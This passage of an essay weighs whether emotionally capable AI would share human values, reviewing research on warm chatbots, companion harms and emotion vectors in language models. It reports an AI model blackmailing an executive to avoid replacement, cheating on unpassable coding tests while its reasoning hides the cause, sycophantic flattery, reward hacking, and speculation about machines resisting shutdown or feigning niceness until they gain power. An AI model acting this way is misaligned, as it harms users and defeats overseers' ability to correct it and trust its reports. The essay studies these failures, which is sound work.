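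Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth was responsible for the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only those tests would miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

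The researchers may have partly built the result into the training, because their definition of warmth included "validating language", and a model that learns to validate people may learn to agree with them. That would not explain why the warm models also made more mistakes on plain questions, where the user had expressed no belief to agree with. The researchers suggest two other explanations. People often soften the truth when they are being kind, so the text that models learn from may link kindness with inaccuracy. The people who rate answers during training may also reward a warm answer over a correct one.

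The experiment tested a warm manner, not the ability to recognise emotion. A model could detect that a user is sad and double-check its medical advice. The five models are also old, and companies may train theirs more carefully than the researchers did. So the result shows that developers cannot add warmth and assume that everything else stays the same, but not that an emotionally intelligent machine must be less truthful.

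In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the trade-off already affects products people use. It is weaker evidence than their experiment, since an update can change many things at once and nobody outside the company can tell from the withdrawal how much of the sycophancy was due to warmth.

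### Emotional reliance

Reliance on these machines builds up over months, unlike the harm from a wrong answer, which happens in one conversation. Tobin's *Nobody Asked Us* cites a July 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. About a third had discussed something important with an AI companion instead of a person, and about a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends.

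These figures show that many teenagers use companions, but not how the companions affect them. Teenagers may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, or they may become lonely because the chatbot takes up time they would have spent with friends. A survey taken at one moment could find the same link between loneliness and chatbot use in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to randomly assign people to use chatbots more or less and follow them over time.

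People do become attached to machines that respond to their emotions. Aulbach (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, ethics and empathy*, recounts that users of the companion app Replika were heartbroken when an update in early 2023 removed erotic role-play and suddenly changed their partners. A friend can also change or leave, but a company can alter a very large number of these relationships at once. Even an update meant to make the product safer can hurt people who depend on it.

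The worst reported cases involve delusion and suicide. *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, a newsletter from the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, mentions a man who left his family, convinced that his chatbot had helped him discover the secrets of the universe, and a teenager who killed himself believing he would join his AI companion in the afterlife. David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar", called the alarm a "moral panic". Individual cases can't show how common such harm is or whether the person would have come to harm anyway. But they are a good reason to investigate, and they fit what one would expect of a system that agrees most readily with people in distress.

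### Care and manipulation

A machine has to estimate what someone feels and predict which words will change it, whether it is meant to comfort them or sell them something. For example, Affectiva's software supplied the reward for the robot that taught Spanish, and by Yonck's count in the American Mensa essay, the company had already tested more than 20,000 advertisements and similar media on some five million faces. Better emotion recognition makes a machine more effective at either use, and its objective determines which one it serves.

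In the same essay, Yonck explains that he finds this dangerous because emotions come before much of our deliberate thinking and can alter decisions, perception and memory. A machine that works on them can therefore influence people before they have thought about it. In a mild example from the Loving AI pilot, one participant wrote "AI IS FAKE" on his questionnaire beforehand and said afterwards that he felt disconnected from the robot, Sophia, yet his heart slowed and his reported feelings of love rose like the others'. Julia Mossbridge, who led the project with Ben Goertzel, said, "He didn't want to be affected, but he was." Most of the ten participants also said they knew that Sophia had no ulterior motives. They were probably right about the robot, but people who trust a machine for that reason may forget that the company behind it can have motives of its own.

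In *"Emotional AI" Might Sound Good, but It Could Have Some Troubling Consequences* (Scientific American, 2019), Zeynep Tufekci, who studies technology and society, describes what those motives might lead to. A vending machine could raise its prices for people who look thirsty, and a shop assistant could get a discreet prompt to play on a customer's insecurities. She expects police and border guards to look for people who seem nervous or guilty, and authoritarian governments to look for people who seem unenthusiastic. She concludes that emotional AI, unless properly regulated, could be "a key tool for social control".

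Tufekci accepts the claim that software reads fleeting expressions better than people do, but much of the evidence on faces is less favourable. Inaccuracy would make the sales tips less useful, but it would not make the border safer for travellers, because a guard who trusts the software will stop calm people it has misread. Her examples were also mostly predictions. Evidence that AI systems can change people's minds does not by itself confirm them, because a chatbot may persuade by having more facts and arguments rather than through emotional skill. To show that emotional skill matters, an experiment would have to vary it while keeping the arguments the same.

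### Rules for designers

Some of these problems may be fixable without giving up on emotional machines. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They say it is an open question whether this would preserve both qualities.

In *Emotional Alignment*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that a system should evoke emotional reactions that suit its real capacities and its moral status, meaning whether it matters morally for its own sake. A car has no such status, so a driver who wrecks a borrowed one wrongs the owner, not the car. "Alignment" here means a match between the user's emotions and the machine's nature, not between the machine's objective and human values. According to Schwitzgebel's summary, *The Emotional Alignment Design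 Policy* (2025), designers can break this rule by evoking too much emotion, too little, or the wrong kind.

The Loving AI pilot counted an increase in unconditional love for robots among its successes. Under the rule, Schwitzgebel and Sebo would presumably count the same increase as a design fault if Sophia feels nothing, however pleasant it was for the participants.

Following the rule doesn't have to mean losing the benefits. The University of Chicago's *does a robot need to pretend to be human?* reports on a study, led by graduate student Lauren Wright, of robots that helped teach fourth-grade pupils about empathy and conflict. The robots spoke plainly, without invented feelings or life stories, and still worked well as a supplement to lessons. This suggests that a machine can help people with emotions without pretending to have any.

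The rule does little to prevent manipulation, though. Tufekci's vending machine could evoke no affection and still charge thirsty people more. The rule is also hard to apply when experts disagree about which machines have moral status, as Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge. A designer who leaned, like Yonck, towards giving machines rights as a precaution would have a reason to let users feel some concern for a machine that may feel nothing, and companies that profit from users' attachment would have an excuse to do the same.

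## Would a machine that understands emotions share human values?

In the cases so far, people decided what the machine was for, such as safer driving or selling advertisements. Yonck's larger hope concerns AI capable enough to act largely on its own, and the outcome then depends much more on the machine's objective. In step 2 of his argument, emotion is the source of the machine's priorities. In step 4, people merge with the machine, and this merger requires an understanding of emotion.

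Knowing what a person feels (cognitive empathy) is different from being moved by it (affective empathy) and from acting for that person's good. According to *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, affective empathy appears early in life and exists even in rodents and birds, so it does not seem to need much understanding. Acting for someone's good can occur without either kind of empathy. A con artist knows that his victim is lonely and exploits it. A passer-by may be so upset by an accident that he hurries away, while a tired surgeon feels very little and saves the patient. The chatbots that beat people on emotional intelligence tests showed that they knew what people feel, but the tests could not measure what they would do with that knowledge.

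### Intelligence and goals

The standard reason for doubting that understanding brings good aims is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist.

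Both are claims about what is possible, so they do not show that any particular AI will be indifferent to people. But they do mean that we can't conclude an AI will treat us well just because it understands us. An AI could predict exactly how much a decision will hurt someone and treat the hurt as one more fact about the world. If upset people might switch it off, it would have a reason to soothe them, whatever its goal was.

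Picard's weighting function does not solve this problem, and most AI developers already use something that does a similar job. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which a reward function assigns to each situation and action. The system learns what to pay attention to because attending to the right things earns reward.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that opposes building superintelligence, argues more generally that emotions are one way of doing mental work that a machine could do differently. People investigate things because they feel curious, but a machine could calculate how useful new information is likely to be. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without enjoying it. The page also imagines an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with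 titanium cubes. That AI would have an excellent weighting function that gave no weight to people.

The worry about a machine that knows but does not care partly assumes that designers must fix its goal before it has learned anything. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* points out that today's networks do not seem to improve in sudden, unpredictable leaps while they are still below human level. Developers may therefore be able to let a system learn about people first, then use what it has learned to specify its goal. On this view, which supports Yonck, an understanding of emotion is useful for alignment, though someone still has to connect it to the system's goal.

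### Pearce's argument from shared feeling

The philosopher David Pearce, in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, thinks that anyone who fully understood another's suffering would care about it. He grants that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care, but he considers their knowledge incomplete because they represent the fact of the pain and not what it feels like. A mind that represented the pain fully, he thinks, would feel it. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone touched feel the touch on their own body. He argues that nobody who feels other people's pain as their own can wantonly hurt them.

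This requires much more than accurate prediction. The machine would have to be able to feel, and to understand others by going through their feelings itself. G Gordon Worley III, a commenter on the page, objects that humans may understand others this way because they reuse the machinery for modelling themselves, and that a superintelligence need not be built like that. The machine would also have to respond to a shared pain by helping the other person, rather than looking away or switching off the sharing, as the upset passer-by did.

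Pearce would accept part of this. He says that a robot running a program on a conventional digital computer "can't know or care", so his argument gives no reason to expect benevolence from the machines that companies are building now. He also doesn't promise that the feeling superintelligence he imagines would favour humans. It would share the pain of animals too, and he finds it unclear how it could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on existing in their present form. If he is right, a machine with complete empathy would be benevolent but would disagree with most people about eating meat, and perhaps about much else.

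### Building in affective empathy

Some scientists want to engineer concern for others into machines rather than wait for it to emerge. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2023) argue in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* that moral decisions require empathy, and that alignment therefore does too. This is about as close to Yonck's position as the technical literature comes. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) warn in *Preventing antisocial robots* that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and performing emotion, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. They call for machines that are "artificially vulnerable".

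Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes a plan by Damasio, whose work on emotion and decisions Yonck cites. Engineers would give a machine internal variables that represent its health. The machine would try to keep these in balance, and bad actions would upset the balance. Damasio says an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

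Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the idea in simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Man also co-wrote the call for vulnerable machines. In one set-up, loosely based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, one agent could fetch food, but its partner was stuck at the other end of a row and could not. The first agent could eat the food or carry it to its partner. Each agent's energy fell by 0.003 per step, and the run ended if either agent's level strayed more than 1 from the ideal. The agent earned reward by reducing its "drive", the squared distance between its energy level and the ideal.

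Some agents could observe an outward expression of the partner's state, a simple stand-in for a face. For others, Yoshida and Man added the partner's estimated drive to the agent's own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

| What the agent had | Average steps before either agent failed |
|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression | 356 |
| A share in the partner's drive | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,625 |

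A partner that starts at the ideal level and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the agents that could only observe seem to have let their partners starve. In a simpler version of the task, agents with a share in the partner's drive had a motive to help, but they gave food more or less indiscriminately. Those that could also see the partner's state gave more when the partner needed it.

An agent whose reward includes its partner's welfare can be expected to help, so the more informative result is that seeing the need had no effect on its own. The experiment also used tiny networks in a toy world, and the agents read each other by assuming that both expressed their states in the same way. A chatbot has no energy level or face of its own from which to learn how a hungry human looks. Yoshida and Man set the 0.5, which is a weighting function in Picard's sense, by hand. If they had set it to zero,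 the agent would have had the same abilities but no reason to share.

Vulnerability carries risks too. A machine with its own health to protect may resist being shut down. If it could really suffer, building it might be wrong in itself. *Artificial consciousness* mentions a proposal to suspend research on conscious machines until 2050 for that reason.

### Learning what people want

Alignment researchers mostly take a different route. In value learning, a system infers what people want from their choices, words and reactions, and adopts that as its objective. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, explains that researchers turned to this approach because hand-written rewards kept going wrong. In the 1990s, for example, two students built a football-playing program and gave it a small reward for taking possession of the ball. It learned to vibrate beside the ball,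 taking possession many times a second.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act, works out which reward would explain the behaviour, and adopts that reward. Researchers at Stanford used it to teach a model helicopter stunts from expert pilots' demonstrations. But people can't demonstrate everything they want. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred comparisons, which took about an hour, the robot could do a backflip. OpenAI later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT.

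Emotional reactions could add to this evidence. Imagine a system that suggests a plan for the weekend and is 50% sure that the user dislikes it. The user frowns with probability 0.8 if they dislike the plan and 0.3 if they don't. When a frown appears, the system should update its estimate:

P(dislike | frown) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

A missing frown lowers the figure to about 22%. The 0.8 and 0.3 are invented, and real frowns are hard to read, so at 73% the system would often do best to ask. Still, emotion recognition could help with alignment in this way, because people do not always say what they dislike.

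It works only if the system treats the frown as evidence about what the user wants. If the objective is only to reduce frowning, the system could stop mentioning bad news, which is the same trick the football program used.

Christian also notes that a carer must often refuse a request, particularly from a child, and that adopting a person's goals does not tell a machine when to refuse. Human feedback steers a model towards whatever the raters prefer, which raises the question of whose approval counts. Approved behaviour also does not prove shared values. According to *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome once it had real power.

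### Raising mood or serving welfare

Suppose a user shows a chatbot the first draft of a novel and plans to leave a job to write full time. The draft is weak. The system predicts the effects of two replies, scored here on an arbitrary scale:

| Reply | Mood today | Welfare over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +2 | −3 |
| Candour | −1 | +4 |

The system praises the draft if its objective is to raise the user's mood and gives an honest opinion if its objective is to serve the user's welfare, even though its predictions and its understanding of the user's feelings are the same in both cases. In the Oxford experiment on warm chatbots, real models drifted towards flattery.

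*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) applies this to adolescents, arguing that chatbots that soothe every upset keep young people from learning to cope. It is a position paper, not an experiment, and it acknowledges that someone with social anxiety may stop using a colder system before getting any help. A good counsellor offers both warmth and candour, but has to judge when the person is ready for candour.

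"Serve welfare" is also harder to define as an objective. Someone who decided in the morning to stop drinking may badly want a drink that evening. Both the decision and the craving are real, and reading the craving perfectly does not settle which one the machine should serve. The conflict is even plainer between people. A promotion that delights one colleague disappoints another, and a system that reads both faces correctly still needs a rule for choosing between them.

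The philosopher Michael Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, a paper from a 2017 conference, proposes to handle these problems by instructing the AI to love humanity. He means the love found between close friends and family, together with compassion. Psychologists report that people consider it essential to love to be invested in the other person's well-being for that person's own sake. An AI that loved people would not put electrodes in everyone's brain, as one told to maximise happiness might. It would not grant every wish either, just as a friend who loves both Abe and Bea will not help Abe if he wants Bea ruined. Prinzing wants the machine to love everyone equally, so that nobody could use it against anyone else.

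Of the proposals here, this one best captures what Yonck seems to want, and Prinzing is right that the machine could learn from many real examples of love. But nearly all of those examples show love that favors particular people. Parents do not love every child in the world as they love their own, so the machine would have to extrapolate to a kind of love that people rarely show. Prinzing also sets aside the problem of how to get such a concept into a machine. He mentions a zealot who forcibly converts people for their own good, but trusts a superintelligence to have better views about well-being.

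Instructing today's chatbots to care has had modest results. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, told Crable that she could easily prompt them to adopt callous personas, but that strongly prosocial prompts left them "just kind of neutral". The models may already have been about as kind as their training allowed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) defined a friendly AI by what it does and left open whether it has anything like human friendship instincts.

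### Emotions inside language models

Researchers can now look for something like emotion in a working system. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a pattern of activity that represents a concept such as "desperate" or "calm".

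The vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000.

The team tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activity while it worked, a method called steering. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often identified the situation as a test.

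| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one of the cheating runs, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so a person reading it would have missed the cause.

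This is the best evidence yet for a version of step 2. The vectors also changed which activities the model said it preferred, so something modelled on human emotion helps to set the model's priorities, but it does not reliably push them towards human values. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When steered towards "loving", it told a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters that this was "a profound gift". Steering towards "calm" prevented blackmail but encouraged flattery, so no single emotion made the model better in every respect. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the manner of a trusted adviser and treating spikes of desperation as a warning sign. They do not claim that the model feels anything. The same vectors also track the emotions of users and fictional characters, which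 suggests that the model learned them from human writing.

Other teams have found related effects. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) recovered the same arrangement of emotions from negative to positive in two small open models, so it is not unique to Claude. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that certain emotions improved both ability and safety, though more of an emotion was not always better. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compared emotional steering with pushes in random directions. The strongest random push changed the model's output more than the basic positive-negative vector did, although a cleaned-up vector did better. The paper concludes that the effects do not show "a uniquely emotional mechanism". This does not invalidate Anthropic's blackmail figures, but some of the apparent effect of emotion may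 be a model's general sensitivity to interference.

### Merging with the machine

Yonck's step 4 would avoid the problem of a separate machine with separate goals. The idea is that people who absorb the AI's abilities stay in charge because they are the superintelligence. In support, Kurzweil writes in his review that people have been merging with their technology for a long time. He adds that Yonck answers critics who call the project playing God by saying that this is what humans do. In a companion review on the same page, Kurzweil hopes that people will use AI as "brain extenders" to keep up with economic change.

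The long history of tool use supports the argument less than it seems to. An AI component trained to suggest thoughts or weigh options would have an objective, unlike a stone axe or a pair of spectacles. If its developers had trained it to raise its owner's mood, it would flatter the owner from the inside, where this would be harder to notice. Meeting Kurzweil's condition that the technology must "master" human emotion would only make it better at flattery. A company might also control the component's updates, as Replika's maker did when it altered users' companions overnight.

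Another problem is that a very capable AI would have to be safe before people connected themselves to it, yet the merger is supposed to make it safe. Developers might also build a superintelligence long before anyone can build the connection. Gradual merging is the best answer to the first problem, since people could stop at each stage if something went wrong. But that works only while their judgement remains independent of the device, and it wouldn't stop a rival from building a separate machine faster.

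Even if people merged perfectly with machines, they would still have conflicts with one another, and each side would have more power to pursue them. Sharing feelings directly might not help either. Pearce, who has high hopes for empathy, expects that most people would find mutual mind-reading traumatic and that most personal relationships would "collapse in acrimony". The partnership Yonck has described more recently, in which people and machines stay separate and divide the work, avoids some of these dangers. But a separate machine needs its own objective, and merging was meant to remove that problem.
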